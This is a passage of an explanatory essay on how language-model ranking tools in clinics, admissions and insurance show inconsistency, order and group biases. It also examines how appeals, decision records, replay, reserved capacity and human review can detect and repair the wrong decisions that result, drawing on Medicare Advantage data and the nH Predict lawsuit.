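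A model's average performance can hide this variation. In *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, GPT-5.1 had an unremarkable average score over 54 cases. But its scores for the same case had a typical standard deviation of 2.69 on a 15-point scale, about twice that of the next most variable model, and its scores for one case varied by 11 points. Hard cases may be the least stable. *Could ChatGPT and co. replace forensic experts?* reports that chatbots gave conflicting opinions on medical liability in five of 27 sets of repeated requests, and four of those five sets concerned the most complex cases.

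When a model compares files in pairs, its answers can also conflict within a single run. Pokharel and colleagues recommend measuring this separately from changes between runs:

ζ = 1 − (circular trios found / most circular trios possible)

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The five patients at Ana's clinic form ten trios, at most five of which can be circular. If the model puts Ana ahead of Ruth, Ruth ahead of Idris and Idris ahead of Ana, and no other trio is circular, ζ is 0.8. If a second run only swaps Ana and Ruth in the list, nine of the ten pairs keep their order, and τ is also 0.8. The swap decides who gets the second appointment, even though τ seems high.

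Neither measure can replace the other. A program that shuffled the patients at random would have no circular trios, yet its list would change every time. Pokharel and colleagues tested three models on emergency patients and homeless households, and found that Llama had the fewest circular trios while Qwen had the most stable rankings. Both measures can also miss bias, because a model that always ranked women lower could get a perfect score on each.

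### Order, wording and layout

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 models to choose between pairs of CVs for 70 professions. The models chose the first-listed candidate in 63.5% of about 30,700 decisions, and 21 of the 22 significantly favored the first position. Each pair appeared twice with the names swapped, so differences in the candidates' qualifications can't explain this preference.

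*Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) found that three older models tended to choose the first of two strong candidates but the second of two weak ones. When GPT-4o-mini compared a man with a woman, it chose the candidate in the favored position 92.8% of the time. Its preference for women was much weaker, and it chose the woman 54.8% of the time.

An order effect does little harm when it only breaks a tie, but Yin and colleagues show that it can also override a real preference. Suppose a model values Ana's case at 5.1 and Ruth's at 5, then adds 0.2 to whichever letter comes first. If the clerk happens to upload Ruth's letter first, the model picks Ruth, 5.2 to 5.1, even though it values Ana's case more.

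Long lists have the same problem. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models chose from up to 160 options, and their choices clustered near the start of the list. The choices still clustered there when the numbering was reversed, so the models weren't just favoring low numbers. A clinic that pastes in all sixty letters in alphabetical order may give Mr Adams an advantage over Ms Young every week.

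Layout and style matter too. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same Korean triage data in different formats. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.57 with commas between the facts and 0.50 with each fact on a new line. On American data the format made almost no difference. Pokharel and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that judged text tended to favor longer passages. In a large hiring experiment, *AI self preferencing in algorithmic hiring*, by Jiang and colleagues, found that models preferred résumés they had written themselves. If that carries over to referrals, Ruth could gain an advantage because her doctor drafts letters with the model the clinic uses.

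### Group influence

In the largest study of how patients' social groups influence models' recommendations in emergency cases, published in *Nature Medicine*, Omar and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 cases, half real and half synthetic. They gave each patient 32 different social descriptions without changing the medical facts, and nine models produced more than 1.7 million outputs. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for other groups. They were also more likely to recommend advanced scans for high-income patients.

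The models did not always favor privileged patients. Being ranked as more urgent can help a patient in a queue, but an unnecessary procedure or psychiatric assessment can hurt her.

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) looked more closely at gender by making 9,346 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. They based the cases on records from a Boston emergency department and had five models assign ESI levels. The two levels differed in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano and 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super, with the other models in between. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the less urgent level to the woman about 2.15 times as often as to the man, and Gemini-3-Flash 1.34 times as often. Nemotron-3-Super gave it to the man slightly more often than to the woman.

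Removing names, ages and genders cut Gemini's rate of changed triage levels from 11.7% to 0.5%, close to the 0.4% from rerunning identical cases. Its agreement with the human triage levels fell only slightly. Removing the same details eliminated DeepSeek's bias against women, but part of it returned when the researchers left ages in. Hiding age isn't safe in general, because the same symptom can be much more worrying at 75 than at 25. Less obvious details can also carry social information. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested positive and negative versions of 32 such details and found that they led to discriminatory triage.

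Lee and colleagues found a different pattern when they assigned 12 combinations of sex and race to patients from a set of 205 emergency cases. Three of the seven models rated white men least urgent or tied for least urgent. On a scale where lower numbers are more urgent, GPT-4o-mini gave them an average level of 3.05, against 2.38 for Native Hawaiian women. Gemini-2.0-Flash and o3-mini showed no statistically significant differences. A clinic therefore can't use a study of another model to predict which group its own will disadvantage.

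The two studies also found different effects from step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning reduced the group differences in Lee and colleagues' study, but it made gender swaps change the result more often for four of Young and Matthews's five models. Both findings could be right if reasoning adds random variation while reducing bias towards any one group.

A model's bias can also depend on whether it compares candidates or scores them separately. In Rozado's study, models that had to choose between a man and a woman chose the woman 56.9% of the time, but when they scored the same CVs one at a time, the difference was negligible. If a university tests its model on single applications and then uses it to compare applicants in pairs, the test could miss this bias.

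### How consistent people are

People may triage no better than AI systems. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, describes an audit of 5.3 million visits to 21 American emergency departments, which compared the ESI level given on arrival with the care each patient needed. The level was wrong in 32.2% of cases. Most errors rated patients as too urgent, but 176,131 patients were rated as not urgent enough, and Black patients were about 19% more likely than White patients to be among them. This is weaker evidence of bias than a swap test, because the patients in the two groups may have differed medically, but it still means a hospital can't treat its current triage as a neutral standard.

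A swap test, which changes one detail about a patient and compares the resulting decisions, doesn't work on a nurse who remembers the patient. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) describes training a model to imitate nurses' past decisions, then running the test on the model by changing the patient's gender. Young and Matthews report that this method, applied to more than 150,000 admissions in Bordeaux, gave women a less urgent level about 2.1% more often than men with the same presentation. If the model imitates the nurses well, this figure estimates their bias.

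People who decide legal claims can differ far more. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees independently assess 166 papers in 2014, they reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. University admissions involve similar judgment, though tutors assess different material.

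### What rerunning a score can change

Suppose a university admits everyone who scores at least 70. A model's scores for the same application vary with a standard deviation of 5, and one applicant averages 73 over many runs. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that any single run puts her below the cutoff is

Φ((70 − 73) / 5) = Φ(−0.6) ≈ 27%

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. The university usually runs the model once, so it doesn't know her average. If all it has is a single score of 73, the chance that a second run falls below 70 is about 34%, because the first score may have been lucky.

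Averaging several independent runs reduces the risk:

| Runs averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of falling below 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 27% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 12% |
| 9 | 1.7 | 4% |
| 25 | 1 | 0.1% |

But averaging removes only what varies from run to run. Suppose the model takes six points off this applicant because her teacher's reference is in clumsy English, so that her average is 67 instead of 73. With one run, she still has a 27% chance of getting in, but averaging 25 runs cuts that to 0.1%, which makes her unfair rejection almost certain.

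Averaging repeated runs also doesn't remove order effects if the files stay in the same order. Shuffling them between runs is better, but Yin and colleagues warn that it may not be enough. If a model always picks the first of two files, each file wins half the time and the result is a tie, even if the model has a preference. They suggest repeating the comparison at a higher temperature, which makes the model's answers more random, so that a weak preference can appear.

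Taking a model's most common answer over repeated runs also doesn't correct a mistake it usually makes. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, ran 45 cases ten times through each of 22 models and found that this method lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 percentage points. Taking the least urgent answer raised it by 4 points, because the models mostly recommended too much care. A hospital shouldn't copy that rule on this evidence, since only two of the cases were emergencies and the test could barely measure the danger of missing one.

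Repeated runs may be more useful for choosing which files a person should read. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* describes a system that runs each case five times and keeps only the cases where its answers closely agree. At a strict threshold, it kept 49% of cases, answered 98.9% of those correctly, and left the rest to people. The skin clinic could send a consultant the letters that get different answers across runs, though a letter that the model misjudges in the same way every time would never reach her.

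### One model used everywhere

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that a consistent model can do a kind of harm that varied human error does not. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An employer who picks staff by an arbitrary criterion, such as purple shoelaces, chooses badly but doesn't necessarily wrong the people she rejects.
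2. If many employers use the same model, or models trained on the same data, they may all reject the same people.
3. Shutting someone out of most jobs or loans is a serious harm and needs a justification.
4. An arbitrary criterion can't provide one, because it doesn't even serve the employers' own aims.
5. Rejecting the same people everywhere on an arbitrary criterion is therefore wrong, even if a single rejection is not.

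Suppose 1,000 well-qualified applicants apply to the same five universities, and each university wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the universities make their mistakes independently, an applicant's chance of five rejections is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so almost certainly everyone gets at least one offer. If all five use one model that always gives the same applicant the same answer, 100 applicants get no offers. Each university's error rate is 10% in both cases, and its error rates for men and women or for different races may also be the same in both.

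This can also happen within one clinic. A patient the model underrates may stay below the cutoff every week, whereas a rota of consultants would give her a fresh chance each time.

One objection is that human mistakes aren't independent either. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 83,000 job applications in which distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. If an applicant meets the same prejudice at every firm, it doesn't help much that a different person holds it each time. So the contrast between 100 excluded applicants and none exaggerates the difference, though the decisions of asylum judges and conference reviewers show that people's judgments can vary a great deal.

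How uniform models are in practice is also uncertain. Two hospitals that use the same model with different instructions may get different rankings, and random inconsistency in the model's output will make those rankings differ more. But all 22 models Rozado tested favored women in paired comparisons, so buying from different suppliers may not bring much variety. That supports Creel and Hellman's concern about shared training data.

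One correction to a shared model would help everyone, while retraining a thousand recruiters would take years. This is an advantage only once someone has found the fault.

Creel and Hellman would use several models of similar quality and pick one at random for each decision. Different employers would then sometimes reach different results about the same person. This deliberately treats like cases differently, which seems acceptable for jobs, where several candidates are often equally suitable and a rejected one can apply elsewhere. In a cancer clinic it would be acceptable only between patients who are nearly tied. Averaging the models instead would produce steadier scores, but it would create a single new model that rejects the same people each time.

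The argument's first premise is about private employers and lenders, but a public hospital has to ignore irrelevant factors even if no other hospital uses its model. Ana's complaint about her doctor's English therefore doesn't depend on how many clinics have the same fault.

### What only an audit can find

An audit can reveal a pattern that doesn't show in the reason for any one rating, even an accurate reason, but only if it covers enough cases. Suppose the skin clinic swaps the gender on all sixty letters, and its model changes ratings at the same rates as Gemini-3-Flash in Young and Matthews's study. About seven ratings would change, perhaps four to the women's disadvantage and three to the men's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over 9,346 pairs, the same rates give roughly 630 changes against women and 470 against men, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

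What an audit finds depends on the test it uses. Young and Matthews found that DeepSeek's ratings, compared with later hospital admissions, were about equally well calibrated for men and women, but that swapping a patient's gender often worked against women. An auditor who checked only calibration would have missed this. Swapping the gender changed Nemotron's rating in more than four cases out of ten, but the changes nearly cancelled out, so an auditor who compared only average ratings might pass it.

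An audit measures the model's overall behavior, so it doesn't show how the model treated Ana. If the clinic finds that clumsy English lowers ratings by an average of two points, her letter may have lost five points or none.

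## What an appeal can examine and repair

Someone has to review Ana's own case to find out whether she lost her place because of her doctor's clumsy English. The kind of appeal determines what that person can find and correct.

### Three kinds of appeal

In a fresh decision on the merits, a new decision-maker decides what the right outcome is and replaces the old one with it. A shop manager does this when she hears a customer's complaint and decides for herself whether to give a refund. At the skin clinic, a consultant would read the letters, accept any new evidence and rank the patients herself, without needing to know how the model had ranked them.

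The reviewer can check whether the clinic followed its own procedure by comparing the inputs, instructions and outputs stored in the decision record with what the clinic says it does.

In judicial review, a court examines whether the decision was lawful. If it finds a fault, it normally sends the case back to the clinic rather than ranking the patients itself.

| Complaint | Fresh decision | Record check | Judicial review |
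|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic left out test results that Ana sent in time | Ranks her with the results | Finds the omission | May find the procedure unfair |
| Ana's letter wrongly says that she can work | Corrects the fact and ranks her again | Finds nothing wrong | May help if the true fact is beyond dispute |
| Mei's son should count for more | Can give him more weight | Finds nothing wrong | Leaves the weight to the clinic |
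| Nobody read the letters before the clinic booked patients | Gives the patient who appeals a proper decision | Finds this in the log | May find the decision unlawful |

A record check would clear the clinic of Ana's main complaint, because the model processed exactly the letter the clinic gave it. Only a fresh decision can address all four complaints, but it gives people who appeal a second chance that others don't get. If half of all consultants would give Ana an appointment, she has an even chance of winning her appeal whether or not anyone made a mistake.

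The clinic could reduce this advantage by telling reviewers to change a rank only if it is clearly wrong. Appeal bodies often defer this way because the first decision-maker is an expert or met the person. The case for deference is much weaker when a model made the first decision from the letter alone, because the reviewer can read the letter too.

*Contestability*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, advises government agencies that using AI should not limit anyone's usual rights to merits or judicial review. An agency should tell people if AI materially influenced a decision with a significant effect on them, even if the system only made a recommendation to an official. It should also have someone who can answer a court's questions about the decision. A hospital that rents a commercial model may have nobody on staff who can do this.

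### The decision record and replay

A reviewer can check or repeat a model's decision only if the clinic has kept a full record:

- the file exactly as the model received it, without anything the software cut for length
- the other files in the same run and their order, if the model compared patients
- the full instructions, the model version and its settings
- every score, comparison and rationale, with the time the model produced it
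- the number of appointments and the cutoff
- what the consultant saw, when she saw it, and what she changed and why

Much of this is other patients' medical information, so an independent reviewer would have to examine it on Ana's behalf.

With this record, the clinic can replay the decision. It first runs the original files many times, unchanged, to see how much the model's rankings vary. Then it corrects the disputed fact and runs the files the same number of times. A third set of runs, with an irrelevant sentence added to Ana's letter, shows whether almost any edit would have changed her rank.

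If Ana comes third in 44 of 50 unchanged runs, the original result was typical of the model, and the record probably contains everything that mattered. If she comes third in only two, either the original run was a fluke or the record is missing something, and the clinic has no good reason to defend her rank.

If the corrected letter gets her an appointment far more often than the original, the wrong fact is probably why she didn't get one. That is a strong reason to reverse the decision, but it doesn't show that the model gives work the right weight.

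An unchanged result after a correction can have several explanations. The other patients' needs may outweigh the corrected fact, the model's ranking may not depend on whether patients can work, or another sentence, such as "on sick leave since March", may already have indicated that Ana can't. A limited number of runs can also miss a small chance of an appointment. If Ana gets no appointment in 50 corrected runs, her true chance could still be nearly 6%, because a 6% chance fails 50 times in a row about one time in 20.

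A clinic shouldn't write to a patient, "We ran your case again and our decision was correct," because a model that marks down clumsy English will do so every time the case is rerun. Rerunning the case also can't show what a consultant would have done with only the corrected letter, since she has already read the original.

Suppliers regularly retire models. If the supplier retires the clinic's model before Ana appeals, the new model can produce a new ranking but can't show why the old one ranked her third.

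A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can keep a copy, and one that rents a model can require the supplier to keep that version available until the appeal deadline. It can also run the letters near the cutoff through the model several times on the day it ranks them, and store the results. If Ana's clinic has done none of this and she raises a plausible doubt, a person should decide her case from scratch, because the clinic can't hold her to a result that it has made impossible to check.

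### Appeals against American health insurers

The best evidence on appeals comes from US health insurance, because insurers there refuse millions of requests a year and have to report some of the outcomes. Like the clinic, an insurer judges a file against a broad standard, and it increasingly uses software to do so. But an insurer has no fixed number of places, so approving one patient's care doesn't push another down a list.

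The best figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's insurance for older and some disabled people. These plans cover care that is "reasonable and necessary", and Ziegler explains in *AI-Generated Denials* that neither Congress nor the responsible agencies have given this phrase a binding definition.

Patients can appeal in five stages. The insurer first reconsiders the case, using a different doctor. If it still refuses, it must send the case file and the tools it used to decide to an independent reviewer. After that, the patient can go to an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and finally a federal court.

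KFF, a health policy research organisation, published the latest figures on appeals in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). In 2024, insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests for prior authorization, which is approval for care before the patient receives it. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

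It is tempting to conclude that about 80% of refusals were wrong. Call the share of refusals that people appealed *a*, the share of those that insurers overturned *r*, and the share of wrong refusals among those nobody appealed *u*. If every overturned refusal was wrong and every upheld one was right, the overall error rate is

*e* = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

For 2024, this is 0.093 + 0.885 × *u*, and the appeals data don't contain *u*:

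| Wrong refusals among those nobody appealed | Wrong refusals overall |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.3% |
| 4.2% | 13% |
| 50% | 53.5% |
| 80.7% | 80.7% |
| 100% | 97.8% |

The data fit every row equally well. The 80.7% row holds only if people appeal regardless of how strong their case is, which is unlikely. Ziegler also points out that an insurer may reverse a refusal because it received new documents, so even the overturned refusals were not all mistakes when they were made.

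Federal inspectors got closer to the overall rate of wrong refusals by examining refusals whether or not anyone had appealed. Ziegler reports that they estimated 13% of refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. If that rate had held in 2024, about 530,000 refusals would have been wrong, including some 150,000 that nobody appealed.

Any organization that makes these decisions can use the inspectors' method. If an insurer has doctors review 400 randomly chosen refusals that nobody appealed, and they find 4% wrong, the true error rate for such refusals is probably between 2% and 6%. This review would be far more informative than another year of appeals data.

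KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a lower share overturned for 2025, 67%. That figure covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, so it doesn't show that the rate fell. Nobody can repeat the calculation, because insurers didn't have to publish how many appeals they received.

The same analysis found that insurers overturned 47% of appealed refusals in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in plans from the federal insurance marketplace. As one reason for the gap, federal inspectors have suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers may examine first appeals more carefully because only they must automatically send the refusals they uphold to an outside reviewer. A hospital could create the same incentive by sending every unsuccessful appeal to a doctor elsewhere.

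Many patients may not appeal because they don't know they can. In a 2023 survey that Ziegler cites, 35% of people on Medicare weren't sure whether they had a right to appeal, and another 7% thought they had none. A federal audit also found that nearly half of Medicare Advantage insurers sent incorrect or incomplete refusal letters.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

nH Predict is a tool that compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how much care she will need after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing facility. In November 2023, patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth Group, alleging that it used the tool in place of doctors to refuse care. UnitedHealth disputes that the tool makes coverage decisions.

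The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from the lawsuit. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, traces the figure to the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. Only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so if each reversal counts as an error, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to almost 100%.

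The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides state law on the subject, but it allowed the claims for breach of contract and of good faith to continue. UnitedHealth's documents had told customers that clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions, so the patients can argue that the company broke this promise, however accurate the tool was.

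Patients normally have to complete their appeals before they sue, and none of these patients had. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that reached the late stages, so nobody got a final decision to take to court. The judge had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, and he excused the patients from finishing their appeals because doing so would have been futile.

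The same court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to disclose documents about how the tool works, whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw it. UnitedHealth can withhold the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind the tool because the court considered them irrelevant to a contract dispute. The patients' experts can read about the tool, but they probably can't rerun it on a refused claim.

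In May 2026, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the deadlines for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action. Its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September gave the patients until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence. Almost three years after the lawsuit began, the court had still not decided whether doctors or software had refused the care.

### State rules on AI in coverage decisions

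Federal rules require Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's circumstances and to have a health professional review any refusal based on medical necessity. A growing number of states have made rules for other insurance, and KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) surveys these as of April. For example, Illinois lets only a "clinical peer" refuse care as medically unnecessary, Alabama requires AI tools to account for a patient's clinical history, Utah requires insurers to disclose that they use AI, and California requires insurers to assess a tool's accuracy periodically.

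Texas has the most useful rule for checking decisions, because its insurance commissioner can inspect an automated system at any time. An inspector with that power could run the tests that the Minnesota patients can't.

These rules often don't apply when an employer pays its workers' medical claims itself, because federal law generally exempts such plans from state insurance rules. Many large employers have these plans, which cover most workers insured through an employer. The Trump administration has also asked Congress to override state AI laws it considers burdensome, while leaving general consumer protection in place.

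### How much a human reviewer adds

Rules like the one in Illinois depend on a person who is willing and able to disagree with the software. In a 2012 review of evidence from medicine, Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 45%.

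People may defer to advice whatever its source. In Dutch experiments on public decisions, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. Reviewers may also defer less in an appeal than in routine approval, because they start with somebody's objection as well as a recommendation.

Employers can also discourage staff from disagreeing with an AI tool. According to Potter, internal documents from the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built nH Predict set a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's projection, and staff who missed it risked discipline. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) describes work by Michelle Mello and colleagues, who warn that insurers' reviewers may lack the time, expertise and incentives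 to challenge AI recommendations.

*Humans in the lead* (2026), by the law firm Shoosmiths, summarises an Austrian case in which the court looked at an organisation's safeguards to decide whether its decisions were solely automated. The safeguards included training staff to assess cases independently, keeping records, discussing results with the people concerned and offering an independent review. These are sensible conditions for an appeal too, but an organisation could meet them all and still have reviewers who nearly always agree with the model.

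The clinic can measure this by hiding the model's rank from the reviewer in a random half of appeals. Suppose reviewers agree with the model in 90% of appeals where they see its rank, but in only 60% where they don't. Seeing the rank then raises agreement by 30 percentage points. If the effect is that large, the clinic should hide the rank in every appeal until the reviewer has written down her own view.

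### Appeals that AI writes or decides

Patients and doctors can already use AI tools, some of them free according to KFF, to draft an appeal from medical records, the insurance policy and clinical guidelines. These tools could help many people who now give up, but they would also increase the number of appeals. If patients had appealed half of the refusals in 2024, insurers would have received about 2.05 million appeals instead of 470,000. With the same number of doctors reviewing them, each appeal would get less than a quarter of the time.

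Mello and colleagues also note that predictive tools can identify the refusals most likely to be overturned. An insurer could use such a tool to check refusals before sending them, which would spare patients the appeal. It could also use the tool to find refusals that patients are unlikely to challenge successfully, so regulators would need to know how the insurer was using it.

An overloaded appeal body may be tempted to let a second model judge whether the first model's reasons are good enough. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do something close to this. Six language models decided cases by applying written rules on matters such as policies, contracts and basketball transactions. The researchers then checked whether each answer stated all the required conditions, with the right rules and evidence, and combined them correctly.

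In one example, there are two explanations for correctly rejecting a claim. The first is that the claimant missed a deadline, although she had a valid waiver. The second takes the waiver into account and bases the rejection on the policy, which doesn't cover the claim. If she received the first explanation, she could prove that she had a waiver and still lose her claim.

On average, 40.2% of the correct answers that the researchers could assess had an incomplete justification. The share ranged from 24.8% to 76.7%, depending on the model. The researchers then tested how well eighteen existing evaluators, including language models used as judges, could distinguish complete justifications from incomplete ones. On correct answers, the best evaluator had an AUROC (another name for the AUC) of 57.26%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. A model that Zhao and colleagues trained specifically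 for the task reached 69.24%.

The standard is strict, since an argument can be sufficient to support the decision and still count as incomplete. Three experts' combined judgments matched the automatic labels on 87% of a sample, so the labels also contain some errors. But these cases had written rules that determined which grounds an answer should mention. "Greatest clinical need first" gives no list of grounds, so a second model would probably have even more trouble detecting that the reasons for Mei's rank omit something important.

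An insurer could still let AI grant clearly justified appeals and leave every refusal to a doctor, much as Pasquale and Malgieri propose for disability claims. But the skin clinic has too few appointments for that to be safe.

### A right to a human decision

Some people would object to AI deciding appeals, however accurate it was. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq found no general justification for a right to have a human decide. He considered arguments based on accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need to treat them as individuals, and harm to others. He concluded that a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" would usually address concerns about fair procedure, privacy and discrimination better.

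That right would be useful against faults in a system's design, such as a bias against clumsy English. It is less obviously useful when a well-designed system receives a letter containing a mistake. In that case, Ana needs a person or system with the power to correct her case.

Other scholars defend human decisions for reasons that would hold even if AI were more accurate. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that in a democracy, those who judge should also be subject to judgment, as a judge can be a defendant in someone else's court, and a model can never be put on trial this way. The philosopher John Tasioulas similarly argues that debates about replacing judges focus too much on results and neglect answerability and reciprocity, though he doesn't conclude that AI should never replace a judge.

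In 2022, Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that people can't reliably do what the policies expect. The policies may then make a bad system look acceptable. This is a serious problem for a right to appeal if a tired official could satisfy it by just signing off on the decision.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) puts more emphasis on what makes an appeal credible: impartial review, published timelines, access to the necessary material, and remedies that can change both the outcome and the rules. A program may check dates and arithmetic better than a person. But if Mei argues that caring for her son should count as need, someone with authority over the clinic's priorities has to decide, and be able to defend the decision to her and the other patients.

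### Repairing a place in the queue

An insurer that loses an appeal can pay for the care, but a clinic with twelve appointments has to take one from another patient or add a thirteenth. A correction also has to come while it can still help. A university applicant who wins her appeal in November has missed the start of the course, and a customer who complains about her place in a support queue will probably get an answer to her original question before anyone reads the complaint.

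Delay can do much worse harm in medicine, where a later payment can't undo an injury. Carol Clemens, one of the patients suing UnitedHealth, had spent ten days in a nursing facility when she learned that her insurer would stop paying. According to Ziegler's account of her complaint, she couldn't eat solid food or walk without help. She appealed immediately, and the insurer rejected the appeal a day later. She went home on 3 January 2024, fell three days after that and had a severe brain bleed.

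Provisional priority can prevent such harm by giving the person the disputed benefit until someone decides the appeal. The Minnesota court noted an earlier case in which it had found no irreparable harm because the benefits continued during the appeal. Provisional priority works well for a patient already in a nursing facility. At the skin clinic, only 12 of the 60 patients get appointments. If six of the other 48 appealed and received provisional places, six of the original 12 would lose theirs before anyone had found a mistake. The clinic would therefore have to limit provisional priority to urgent cases with strong evidence.

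Fast review avoids this by settling appeals before the list takes effect. The clinic could rank patients on Monday, send each of them the facts it used, accept corrections until Wednesday and book appointments on Friday. Nobody would lose an appointment already promised to them. But two days is very little time for someone who is ill or needs help reading the letter, and Clemens's case shows that a quick answer may not be careful.

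With reserved capacity, the clinic books eleven patients and keeps the twelfth appointment for successful appeals. If these arrive at random and average one every two weeks, one reserved appointment is enough in 91% of weeks. In 61% of weeks nobody needs it, and the clinic can give it to the twelfth patient at short notice. If successful appeals average two a week, one appointment is enough in only 41% of weeks, and the clinic has to reserve more or make fewer mistakes. The burden always falls on the patients just above the cutoff, but they know about it in advance, and nobody loses an appointment they were counting on.

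The clinic can use fast review for factual mistakes and the reserved appointment for appeals that take longer. Universities often have an easier solution, since a lecture course can usually take one more student, and a support team can simply answer the message.

None of this repairs a fault that affects other people. If Ana's appeal reveals that the model marks down letters in clumsy English, moving her up leaves every other patient with such a letter where they were, and most of them won't know they have grounds to appeal. To help them, the clinic would have to fix the model or its instructions, rank the current letters again, and search past records for patients who are still waiting. A deciding body that wants to avoid this work can quietly give in to each person who appeals. The patients accuse UnitedHealth of doing this with claims that reached the late stages, where a final decision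 could have gone to court.
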